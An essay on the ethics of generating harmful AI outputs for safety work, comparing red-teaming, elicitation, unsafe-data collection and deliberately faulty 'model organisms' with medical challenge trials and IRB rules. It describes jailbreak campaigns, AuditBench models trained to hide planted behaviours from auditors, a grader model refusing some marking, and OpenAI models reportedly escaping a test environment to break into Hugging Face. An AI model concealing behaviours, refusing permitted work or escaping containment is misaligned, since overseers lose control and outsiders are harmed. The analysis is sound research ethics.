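# The ethics of producing real harmful outputs to train and test AI safety systems

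## What it means to produce harmful outputs for safety research

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from injuring or wronging people. Some of this research deliberately produces what it aims to prevent, such as weapons instructions, hateful text, break-ins by software agents, and models with built-in faults. A harmful output is any text, image, code or action by an AI system that injures or wrongs someone, or would help someone do so. This work raises the question of whether researchers may produce such outputs, and under what conditions. Medicine faced this kind of question first, because doctors have also exposed people to danger to learn how to protect others.

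One reason to produce harmful outputs is to train safeguard classifiers. These models block harmful requests or outputs, which they learn to recognise from examples of both harmful and acceptable text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built such classifiers. Its engineers first wrote rules about what to allow and what to block, such as allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. They then had Claude write a large number of requests and answers of both kinds, translated some, and reworded others in the style of known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. They trained the classifiers on the resulting text.

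Scoring the classifier took more of the same. The team sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks to Claude with the classifiers and without them. Without them 86% succeeded; with them, 4.4%. The first figure is the one to notice here, since it implies something like 8,600 successful attacks on an unprotected model just to establish a baseline. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people did so over a week, in more than 300,000 exchanges. An automated grader judged each answer by its overlap with the answer that an internal model without safeguards had given. The marking scheme, in other words, was itself a set of harmful outputs. (The grader was Claude, and it refused to mark about 1% of submissions, so safety training got in the way of a safety test.)

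One participant obtained detailed answers to all eight questions with a single method. Earlier, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without doing the same. The two results are not directly comparable, because the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, a problem the public version had fixed. Still, the company learned of a real weakness from people who were trying to extract dangerous material, and it is hard to see how else it would have found it. Its follow-up, Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

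### Four practices that create hazards

A hazard is something that can cause injury, risk is the probability and size of that injury, and harm is the injury itself. A file of working weapons instructions on a locked server is a hazard even if nobody opens it. The risk depends on who could reach the file and what they could do with it, and no harm occurs until somebody acts on the instructions. Safety researchers create hazards in four main ways.

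Red-teaming is the most familiar way to produce harmful outputs for safety research. It means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, describes the usual steps in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). A firm assembles a team and sets objectives. The team writes attacks and enters them into the model, and someone identifies which ones produced harmful outputs. The firm then acts on the findings and may publish them. The hazard arises when an attack succeeds, and it often persists after the exercise because successful attacks make good training data.

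In an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers talk with models and try to make them behave badly. At every turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave each attempt two chances to expose a fault. The researchers used the marked pairs to train a second model that scores harmlessness. They released all 38,961 attacks for others to study.

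That number now looks small. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs open red-teaming competitions, its 19 challenges since September 2024 have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and paid out over $1 million in prizes. For the latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the company lists 4,508 testers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successful breaks. That twelve-day competition produced about four times as many successes as the 2022 study had attempts. Not every break produces dangerous instructions, since the competitions also cover attacks that trick an AI agent into disobeying its user, and the raw count is a poor measure of severity. Only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but at this volume that still leaves a great deal of harmful material for somebody to store.

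Red-teaming usually tests whether a safeguard holds, but a developer also needs to know what the model could do without it. A test score alone doesn't show this, because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Testers use capability elicitation to try to tell the two apart, drawing out the most a model can do in a dangerous field, often with its safeguards reduced. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that break a task into parts, give the model tools such as a command line, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A half-hearted test can therefore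 miss most of what a determined attacker would find.

Developers also remove safeguards. In a 2026 technical report on one of its own tests, OpenAI explained that it runs ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, without the classifiers that would normally block such work. This helps the company estimate the model's maximal ability and decide what safeguards a release needs. Outside experts sometimes get similar access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes a range of access, from early versions with no safety measures to the finished product, but notes that the rawest versions are harder to use and may not show everything the model could do. To measure the upper limit, a developer therefore needs a model with all the training that makes it useful and none of the training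 that makes it refuse. Anthropic keeps models of this kind, called "helpful-only", and they are a hazard for as long as they exist. Uplift studies compare how well human volunteers do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI.

Collecting and labelling harmful data is less visible work, but it probably involves more text than anything except the big competitions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Chinese Qwen models, describes a safeguard classifier built on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, both safe and unsafe. Because models with safety training rarely write unsafe text, the team used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and to refuse. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes another classifier, used a model from 2023 for the same job because older models comply more readily with harmful requests.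 As current models get better at refusing, people who build filters depend more on older models and base models for unsafe text.

People or models then have to label this material. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on each sample, and the team checked their agreement against a small hand-labelled set. People still do some of the labelling, on a smaller scale. For *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous concepts that remain inside models after safety training, one annotator rated 700 items and a second independently rated 100 of them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering ten countries, used two native speakers from each country. Ten of the twenty were co-authors and ten were freelancers hired online.

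A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault so that they can study the fault and its remedies. The hazard is therefore the model itself. The term comes from biology, where researchers study disease in fruit flies and mice. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post, made the case for building such models. Its premise was that almost no strong evidence existed about the most worrying failures, especially AI systems that deceive the people who train them. Waiting for such a failure to occur on its own seemed unwise, so the post proposed producing pieces of it in the laboratory to find out what causes them and which remedies work.

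Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, show what this looks like at scale. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The steps were these:

1. In one version, a helpful-only Claude acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and an ordinary open model trained on those together with 3,000 normal ones. In another version, the model trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had turned up.
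2. The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, which a seriously deceptive model would not do. The team therefore ran automated attacks to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to remove anything revealing, and trained the faulty models to reply in the rewritten way.
3. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Calculating these figures required knowing the right answer in advance, which the researchers did because they had planted it. They released the models and training data publicly.

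A planted fault may be too faint to study, which leaves researchers with a hazard, however slight, and little to learn from it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) began by screening 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed beforehand. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified original did. Seven models passed.

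### Three kinds of harmful output

Outputs from all four practices go by the same name, but they do their damage at different moments, and the ethical question changes accordingly.

Some content wrongs someone by existing, and sexual imagery of children is the clearest example. UK law makes it a crime to possess, show, distribute or make such material, and Ofcom concludes that firms cannot directly red-team for it without exposing themselves to prosecution. A developer's good motives and secure server do not answer the objection to making this material, so the question is whether anyone may produce it at all.

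Information that could help an attacker causes harm only when someone with the intent, materials and skill uses it, so a correct answer to one of Anthropic's chemical-weapons questions injures nobody while it sits in a log. Anthropic noted that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is far harder than submitting it to a grader. The risk depends on who can get the answer and how much it adds to what they could find elsewhere. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause or enable harm, so the term excludes a confident recipe that does not work, which may look alarming in a transcript but be of no use to anyone.

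Other outputs are actions that injure someone directly. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The injury did not require a malicious reader to act on the output. Reviewing the log of such an action cannot prevent it, because it has already happened. The ethical concerns are mainly containment and what researchers owe to people outside it who never heard of the test.

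The same output can be either information or an action. Code that exploits a software flaw is information when a model prints it in a chat window, but it becomes an action when an agent with a network connection runs it. A review that looks only at content, and ignores what the system can reach, will misjudge the second case.

### Who can be hurt

Five groups of people bear the risks, and they differ in how much they know and how much say they have:

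- testers, who write the attacks and read what comes back;
- labellers, who sort harmful material they did not ask for;
- study participants, such as the volunteers in an uplift study, whose own behaviour is the data;
- people depicted or described in an output, who may never find out;
- outsiders, meaning any person or organisation exposed to a study's risks without taking part in it.

The first people harmful outputs can hurt are the testers, even though they know that they are talking to a machine. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teamers are in one respect worse off than content moderators, because they help to make the distressing material instead of only looking at what others have made. A tester who wants to know whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to think and write like a white supremacist for hours. The paper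 cites reports from red-teamers of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt. It also draws on a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real.

Some of this evidence is indirect, since the paper's comparisons with soldiers and slaughterhouse workers concern people who actually killed. And Ganguli and colleagues found that their testers enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. But those testers chose their own topics within their own tolerance, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data overrepresent people who liked the work enough to keep doing it. Together, the evidence suggests that the injury is real for some testers and depends a good deal on what an employer asks of them.

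### What medical ethics supplies

Two documents contain most of the principles at issue. One is the Nuremberg Code, a list of ten conditions for permissible experiments on human beings. It comes from the 1947 judgment in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German doctors and officials for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first condition is the subject's voluntary consent, which the judges called "absolutely essential". Others require that the experiment promise results for the good of society that no other method could provide, that it avoid unnecessary suffering, and that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The subject must be free to stop, and the scientist must be ready to stop if injury looks likely. The code covers consent, necessity and benefit, but it does not protect anyone other than the subject, which is a serious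 gap for AI research.

The Belmont Report, published by a US national commission in 1979, set out three principles for research on human subjects. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and giving extra protection to those who cannot. In practice, it requires informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. In practice, it requires weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives the benefits, and it governs the choice of subjects. The principle of justice applies to a freelance labeller who reads abuse so that millions of users don't have to, even if the labeller signed a consent form.

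In the United States, these principles are applied by an institutional review board, or IRB, a committee that must approve certain research on human subjects before it starts and can demand changes or refuse. Its members must include someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Research that poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination, can qualify for a lighter procedure. An AI model is not a human subject, so when a company's own staff attack the company's own model, there may be no human subject for an IRB to protect, even if the output could endanger thousands of people. Researchers do seek ethics review for the parts of their work that plainly involve people. *DANGERLENS*, for example, sought it for its annotators.

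### Creating a hazard and revealing one

Defenders of red-teaming often say that it only finds weaknesses already in the model, and that it is better for a tester to find them than a criminal. This argument is strong when the public can already use the model, and it suggests testing whether the hazard would exist without the research. A flaw in a released model would exist anyway, whereas the hazard in each of the 56 AuditBench models exists only because researchers created it.

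Many cases fall between revealing a weakness and creating something harmful, partly because one test can do both. A tester who gets a model to write a working attack plan has revealed a weakness, but the plan now exists. The distinction is even less clear in elicitation. Testers who spend weeks building tools around a model until it can do something dangerous have shown what a capable attacker could achieve, but they have also built tools an attacker could use. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* treats the distinction as a matter of degree, measured by how much unrealistic steering a model needs before it fails. Deception after heavy coaching proves only that such deception is possible, whereas deception after ordinary training is evidence about the models companies sell.

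Other things being equal, creating a hazard needs more justification than revealing one, because the researcher causes a danger that nobody faced before. But hazards often differ in how much harm they could do. Training a model to flatter its users creates a trivial hazard, while publishing a way to defeat the safeguards on a widely used model reveals an existing hazard and may do great damage.

Researchers who find an existing danger are still responsible for acting on it. The scandal over the Tuskegee study led Congress to set up the Belmont commission. In that study, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated, even long after penicillin had become the standard cure. The investigators had not infected the men, but they deceived them and withheld the cure. A developer that finds and carefully records a dangerous weakness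 in a model already on sale, but doesn't repair it, likewise fails to act on a hazard it did not create.

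## Challenge trials: infecting volunteers on purpose

In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect consenting volunteers, usually healthy young adults, to learn how an illness develops or whether a vaccine prevents it. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study, by contrast, did not give anyone syphilis. Ethicists who have examined challenge trials largely agree that they can be acceptable, so the trials are a useful precedent for creating a hazard to protect other people.

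Challenge trials are much older than the rules for them. *Trust and Human Challenge Vaccine Trials* (Marshall, 2022) describes a 1796 experiment in which Edward Jenner gave cowpox to an eight-year-old boy, waited for him to recover and then exposed him to smallpox. The boy stayed well, and vaccination followed. The experiment would fail any modern review, since Jenner had only anecdotal evidence, the boy was too young to consent, and nobody took steps to stop the infection spreading. Course slides from NIH, the main US agency for medical research, attribute the controversy over other early trials to inadequate consent, high risk and the use of vulnerable people. The slides teach a framework from *The Ethical Challenge of Infection-Inducing Challenge Experiments* (Miller and Grady, 2001), which held that researchers can run these trials safely for selected diseases that are fully treatable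 or clear up on their own.

### How a challenge trial runs

Researchers first choose a strain of the germ and a dose. They want a well-characterised strain, weakened if the results would still apply to the natural disease. They find the dose by infecting a few volunteers with a small amount and increasing it in steps. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed such trials for Covid-19 at the start of the pandemic. The paper proposed a dose that would make volunteers no sicker than a natural infection would, but would still infect most of those who were unvaccinated, so that the trial could show whether a vaccine worked.

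To test a vaccine, researchers randomly give volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, wait for an immune response, and then expose everyone to the virus. The volunteers stay in isolation until they are no longer infectious, while staff measure their virus levels at least daily and treat anyone who falls ill. About 100 people may be enough because all of them are exposed, whereas a conventional field trial follows thousands of people and waits for some to catch the disease by chance. A group of 100 is too small to reveal rare side effects, so the proposal added a safety study of at least 3,000 vaccinated people who would not be deliberately infected.

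In 2020, a World Health Organization (WHO) working group (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues) published guidance on such trials in *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*. The group recommended infecting the first volunteers one at a time, each only after the previous person's infection had begun to resolve. Drug researchers already worked this way, especially after a trial of the drug TGN1412 harmed several people who had received it at the same time. The group also called for intensive care if needed, long-term follow-up and full compensation for injuries.

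### The first Covid-19 trial

Imperial College London led the first Covid-19 challenge trial in 2021. Its main purpose was to find a safe dose of the virus and to observe an infection from its first hours, and it did not test a vaccine. Killingley and colleagues reported the main results in 2022. Trender, Hellyer and colleagues followed the volunteers for a year and reported their findings in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (2024).

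The team enrolled 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 with no history of infection or vaccination, after blood tests, heart scans and chest X-rays to exclude anyone at higher risk. Staff dripped ten units of the virus into each volunteer's nose, where one unit is the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it. This was the lowest dose the laboratory could measure in culture, according to *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics*. Some of the first volunteers received the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution. Everyone stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days afterwards and went home only after two consecutive days of clear swabs.

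Two volunteers turned out to have developed antibodies before exposure, so the analysis excluded them. Eighteen of the other 34 became infected. One had no symptoms, and the rest had mild illness. Nobody needed hospital care or extra oxygen.

This is reassuring but weak evidence about the size of the risk. The WHO group had estimated that about 1% of infected people in this age range would need hospital care. If that rate had applied to these volunteers, a trial with 18 infections would still have had about a five-in-six chance of ending with nobody in hospital.

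Volunteers did 11 computerised tasks before exposure and during the year of follow-up. Those who became infected scored lower than the others at every later stage, mostly on memory and planning. The researchers had predicted that the gap would close within a year. It didn't, although by day 360 the difference was only just statistically significant, and no volunteer reported lasting problems. After other doctors questioned the ethics of the trial, Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'*, replied that no serious adverse events had occurred and described the changes as "subclinical", meaning too slight to cause symptoms. That description is fair, but without the tests the researchers would not have learned that their prediction of full recovery was apparently wrong.

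### The case for permitting these trials

The WHO group set eight criteria and required a trial to meet all of them: scientific justification, benefits that outweigh risks, public and expert consultation, coordination with other research, a suitable site, careful selection of participants, specialised independent review and rigorous consent. WHO's 2025 guidance for emergencies has seven, as CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures* lists them, because it merges consultation with coordination. Bambery and colleagues had proposed similar criteria in 2016, which Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, summarise together with others. The shared argument has roughly five premises:

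1. The trial will answer a question that matters for public health.
2. No less risky design would answer it as well.
3. The risk to each volunteer is acceptable, and the researchers have reduced it as far as the science allows.
4. Volunteers understand the risk, accept it freely and can leave.
5. The infection stays inside the trial.

If all five premises hold, informed adults in the trial freely choose to accept a limited risk for the sake of others. Critics have raised serious objections to each premise.

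**Does the question matter enough?** Researchers have to claim a benefit before they know whether it will arrive. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that a trial's social value requires some expectation, not just a possibility, that a vaccine will be developed and reach people. Eyal and colleagues had hoped to bring a vaccine forward by months. But the virus spread so fast that conventional trials finished quickly, and the Imperial trial infected its first volunteer about three months after the UK had begun vaccinating the public. The trial still produced useful findings. According to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a 2025 meeting report, one was an unexpected kind of brief infection that caused no symptoms and left no antibodies. These findings were a smaller benefit than the faster vaccine that had made the case for a trial so urgent in early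 2020.

**Is there a less risky way?** Eyal and colleagues argued for judging a challenge trial by its net risk, which is the risk inside the trial minus the risk the same person would have run outside it. Many volunteers would catch the virus anyway, with less monitoring and perhaps no hospital bed. Eyal and colleagues argued that the net risk could be low or even negative if researchers recruited young adults in places where the virus was spreading fast.

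Without a challenge trial, researchers would also have to test the vaccine some other way, and a standard field trial gives an unproven vaccine to far more people. *Vaccine-enhanced disease* reports that a challenge trial usually has around 100 participants and a field trial tens of thousands. If a vaccine made the disease worse, as some candidates against related viruses did in animals, a challenge trial would reveal the problem with far fewer people hurt.

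People who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will not accept Eyal's comparison of totals, because researchers cause infection in a challenge trial but do not raise anyone's chance of it in a field trial. The net-risk argument also favours recruiting people who are already at high risk of infection. The WHO group would exclude those whose risk comes from social injustice, because using them would be exploitation. Background risk can also fall. For example, a volunteer infected in the summer of 2021 might otherwise have been vaccinated within weeks. Eyal's comparison is the right way to choose between two trial designs, but the better one may still be too risky. The WHO group therefore required the absolute risk to be acceptable even where the added risk is small.

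Challenge trials have a good safety record. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 trials with more than 15,000 participants, which found 24 serious adverse events, no deaths and no permanent damage. Even with no deaths among 15,000 people, the true risk of death could be as high as about 1 in 5,000. A review of reported injuries would also miss changes that volunteers don't notice, such as the one in the Imperial trial.

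The usual benchmark for higher risks is living organ donation, which kills between 0.03% and 0.5% of donors. In 2020 the WHO group estimated that Covid-19 killed about 0.03% of infected people in their twenties, so the risk of a trial looked no higher than the bottom of that range. Organ donation is a better comparison than skydiving because a healthy donor accepts the risk of surgery to help someone else. It is still imperfect, because a donor helps a particular patient who needs an organ now, while a volunteer's trial may or may not help unknown people later.

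Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues sort proposals for limiting risk into three approaches. One is to match the risks that society already allows. The bioethicist David Resnik, for example, suggested a cap of 1% on the chance of death or permanent disability. That is high, because a typical trial of 100 people at the cap would be expected to kill or permanently disable one of them. The 1% cap roughly matches an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, 1 in 95, but the risk of a single ordinary car ride is no more than about 1 in 300,000. The limit would therefore differ by a factor of about three thousand depending on whether it was based on a lifetime of car travel or a single ride.

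Another approach is to ask the community. In a UK survey, experts were more willing than the public to let people take part in risky trials, which is a reason not to leave the decision to experts alone.

The remaining approach sets no cap on risk and requires only that benefits justify risks. In a version by Williams and colleagues, the required benefit rises steeply with risk. For a low-risk trial, the expected benefits to the population must at least equal the expected harms to participants. For a medium-risk trial, they must be at least 100 times as large. Where the risk to a participant is *x*%, with *x* at least 1, they must be at least 1,000 × *x*² times as large. A trial with a 10% risk of death would therefore need benefits 100,000 times as large as its harms. This would rule out nearly all such trials without forbidding any in principle.

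Quigley (2024), in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, goes further, arguing that a society that honours volunteer soldiers cannot consistently cap the risks that volunteer research subjects take. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues note the objection that a practice can be socially accepted and still be wrong.

All of these methods depend on a reliable estimate of the risk, and estimates can change greatly. In 2021, one estimate of a healthy volunteer's risk of dying in a Covid-19 trial was about 1 in 10,000. By 2025, with a much milder virus, another estimate was about 1 in 540,000.

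Some critics argued that nobody can give informed consent to a risk that science has not measured. Quigley answers that people can know a risk is uncertain and accept it on those terms, as the first astronauts did. This seems right, but it means consent alone cannot settle whether a trial is ethical. If severe outcomes are possible, the real dispute is about the size of the risk.

Payment raises a different concern, which is that too much money might tempt a poor person to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. It might also lead someone to hide a medical condition, which would make the trial more dangerous than its designers believe. Medical screening helps with concealment but does little about the temptation. The Imperial volunteers received up to £4,565, or about £270 for each day of the minimum 17-day quarantine, not counting the follow-up visits. The team calculated the sum from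 a standard formula and the national living wage.

**Can the infection be contained?** The Imperial trial relied on quarantine, and *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that no participant had detectable live virus by day 28. Volunteers have a right to withdraw from the research at any time, but someone who leaves quarantine on the fifth day could take the virus with them. The right to withdraw therefore cannot include complete freedom to leave the building.

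Critics also worry that a death in a challenge trial could damage public trust in medicine. Quigley regards this as speculation about public behaviour and a matter for politicians. Marshall would count the concern only if consultation with a specific community produced evidence that the trial would hold back later research. Marshall's position is more useful because it requires evidence from opponents without dismissing their concern.

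### How AI safety tests compare

Sen and colleagues have extended the medical criteria to "social challenge studies," their term for research that deliberately introduces risks to participants or online communities, including some cybersecurity research. AI safety tests differ in important details but have the same basic structure, since researchers create a hazard to protect others from a larger one.

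| | Challenge trial | AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | A known strain in a measured dose | Text, code, an agent or a faulty model, often of uncertain strength |
| Who bears most of the risk | The volunteer | Often outsiders; testers and labellers also face distress |
| How long it lasts | Usually days or weeks | Indefinitely, if anyone keeps a copy |
| Containment | Isolation until swabs are clear | Secure servers and closed test environments, but no test can prove that no copy got out |
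| Rescue | Drugs, oxygen, intensive care | Repairing or withdrawing a model, but nothing recalls information that people have read |
| Evidence about risk | Illness and death rates among people already infected | Little comparable data on how often a harmful output leads to injury |

The most important difference between challenge trials and harmful-output tests is who bears the risk. Quigley argues against restricting challenge trials on the assumption that volunteers endanger only themselves, so stopping them overrides their choice for their own good. Someone who objects to a test that produces working weapons instructions is trying to protect other people. The comparisons with organ donors and soldiers fail for the same reason. A donor gives away their own kidney, but a red-teamer cannot accept the risk of a chemical attack on behalf of a city. Consent, fair pay and the right to stop still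 matter for testers, labellers and study participants, but their consent cannot justify danger to people who never agreed to it. The ethics of risk to bystanders needs separate treatment.

Eyal's idea of net risk does apply to AI safety testing, where it can be used to measure the difference between revealing a hazard and creating one. A careful test that only reveals a weakness adds little risk, while a newly built hazard may account for nearly all of the risk. As in medicine, a small addition to a large danger still has to be acceptable in itself.

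The requirements to justify a study scientifically and compare it with other feasible designs apply equally to AI research. So does the rule of using the lowest dose that will answer the question, which AI researchers could follow by producing no more harmful outputs than they need. Anthropic used 10,000 jailbreaks for its 86% baseline. A random sample of 1,000 would have estimated that figure to within about two percentage points and produced roughly 7,700 fewer harmful answers. A larger set may be justified if the aim is to find rare weaknesses, but the researchers should then give that reason. Challenge trials also infect volunteers one at a time, and AI researchers could similarly give an agent tools and network access in stages, stopping at the first unexpected action.

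The practice of choosing low-risk participants is harder to apply to AI. Researchers can study planted faults in small, weak models, which are safer to handle, much as doctors recruit healthy people in their twenties. But this invites the familiar criticism that the results may not apply to the cases that matter most. For medicine, Quigley advises first finding the design with the best overall balance of benefit and harm, and only then asking whether its risks are acceptable. This is good advice for AI too, because even a small hazard is hard to justify if the test teaches nothing about powerful models.

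Site selection and independent review become more important. The WHO group wanted the first Covid-19 trials run only in centres with long experience and suitable facilities, and reviewed by specialists from outside the institution. An AI developer should likewise have to show that its test environment can contain the system it plans to test. OpenAI's test environment did not contain the models that broke into Hugging Face. Outside review matters more because the people at greatest risk have no chance to refuse.

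Numerical caps on risk cannot be applied to AI safety tests, at least for now. A cap of 1% per volunteer has no clear meaning when the possible victims are unknown and one leak could injure nobody or thousands. For the same reason, nobody can supply a credible *x* for the formula of Williams and colleagues, so it fails too. Rescue treatment has only a partial equivalent, the duty to fix the flaws a test finds and to shut down a system that escapes. Because rescue is so limited, containment has to be stronger than in medicine, and researchers need to decide before the test which outputs they will destroy.

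Public consultation may be the criterion that gains the most importance when applied to AI tests. In the community approach that Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe, a community can reject a trial as too risky even when individual volunteers are willing. Community approval is weaker than individual consent, since a majority can accept a danger that a minority would refuse, and it is hard to say which community should decide about a hazard that could spread anywhere. But outsiders cannot all consent individually, and consultation would give at least some of them a say before the test begins.

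## Minimal risk and what ethics committees are allowed to weigh

IRBs in the United States follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. The rule grew out of abuses in medical and behavioural experiments, and it protects the people being studied, but the greatest danger in AI safety tests is often to people outside the study.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) classes research as minimal risk if the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated in the research" are no greater, "in and of themselves", than those people ordinarily meet in daily life or in "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". The government's online edition, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, still listed the same sections in June 2026. Because the definition considers both how likely a harm is and how bad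 it would be, a study with a very small chance of death can still qualify, since an ordinary car ride also carries such a chance. Discomfort counts too, which matters for testers whose job is to read abusive text and who face no physical danger.

### Whose daily life?

CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* points out that "daily life" in the definition could mean the life of a healthy person in ordinary circumstances or the life of the people in the study. For a content moderator who spends every working day on violent material, another week of it would be minimal risk on the second reading but probably not on the first. An ugly consequence of the second reading is that researchers may impose more risk on people whose lives are already worse.

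Most of the debate about minimal risk concerns children. Because they cannot consent, the rules set low limits on the risks they may face. *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* (Binik) rejects both readings. The later *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) nevertheless defends the daily-life standard against three rivals: the risks of routine medical examinations, of charitable activities and of family life. Binik argues that people accept everyday risks as a reasonable trade-off between safety and a meaningful life. On that reasoning, a risk is not acceptable just because someone faces it often. For example, a moderator who reads abuse because no other work is available has not obviously made a reasonable trade-off.

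### What the classification decides

A study can be "minimal risk" without being "exempt from review", or the reverse, though people often treat the two as the same. The exemptions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) depend on the type of activity, and the words "minimal risk" do not appear in the list. Two categories matter most for AI research. One covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behaviour. The other covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and not likely to have a significant lasting effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. One example in the regulation is playing an online game.

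Both exemptions also have a privacy condition. A study meets it if the researchers record answers in a way that hides who gave them, or if disclosing the answers would not expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. If neither is true, an IRB can do a limited review of the privacy arrangements instead. A study that deceives participants does not qualify for the second exemption unless they agreed beforehand to be misled.

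*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that the exemption was for research where IRB review would probably add little protection. That reasoning is sensible when only the participants are at risk, but it leaves out most of what a reviewer would want to know about a study that collects working weapons instructions.

A finding of minimal risk matters when a study is not exempt. The board's chair or one or more experienced members can give expedited review to research on an official list of suitable types, unless the reviewer judges the risk to be more than minimal. These reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board, which has at least five members, can reject it. A minimal-risk finding can also allow researchers to waive or modify informed consent.

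### The approval criteria

An IRB may approve a study only if it meets every criterion that applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists seven main ones:

- The researchers have minimised risks to subjects, using a sound design that exposes nobody unnecessarily.
- Risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the expected knowledge.
- The selection of subjects is equitable.
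- Each subject, or a legal representative, will give informed consent as far as the rules require it.
- The researchers will document that consent, unless the board properly waives the requirement.
- Where appropriate, someone will monitor the data to keep subjects safe.
- Where appropriate, there are adequate provisions for subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of data.

Studies with people vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners or those who are economically disadvantaged, need extra safeguards.

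Under the second criterion, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for considering. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

This clause may exclude the main danger of hazardous AI research. Suppose a team gets a model to produce accurate instructions for making a poison, and someone later uses a leaked copy to hurt people. The injury comes from applying knowledge gained in the research, which is roughly what the clause describes. Yet a board must count the importance of that knowledge when it asks whether the risks are worth taking. The board can therefore count the instructions' value for building better filters but leave out the risk that someone uses them as a weapon.

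The clause can also be read more narrowly. A leak a week after the study ends is hardly "long-range", and a poisoning is very different from a change in public policy, the clause's own example. That example suggests that the drafters wanted to stop boards from blocking research because members disliked where its conclusions might lead. That purpose is good, because a committee that could veto unwelcome ideas would endanger science. Checking whether a file of weapons instructions is secure is a different task, because it doesn't involve predicting what society will do with a theory.

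Even on the narrower reading, the criterion covers only "risks to subjects". A board could decide that a leak is not a long-range effect and still have no criterion for weighing the danger to a city. The gap is clearer in the case of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was applying knowledge when the damage occurred, so the clause would not have applied, but the people at Hugging Face were not subjects either. Deleting the clause would therefore not give boards a criterion for weighing either kind of harm.

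A determined board does have some room to consider dangerous outputs, as does its institution, but only if someone chooses to raise the matter. The "confidentiality of data" criterion is mainly about subjects' privacy, but it could reasonably include keeping dangerous answers secure. Boards must also be able to judge research against applicable law and professional standards. Institutional officials may refuse a study that the IRB has approved, though they can't approve one it has rejected.

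### Who counts as a human subject

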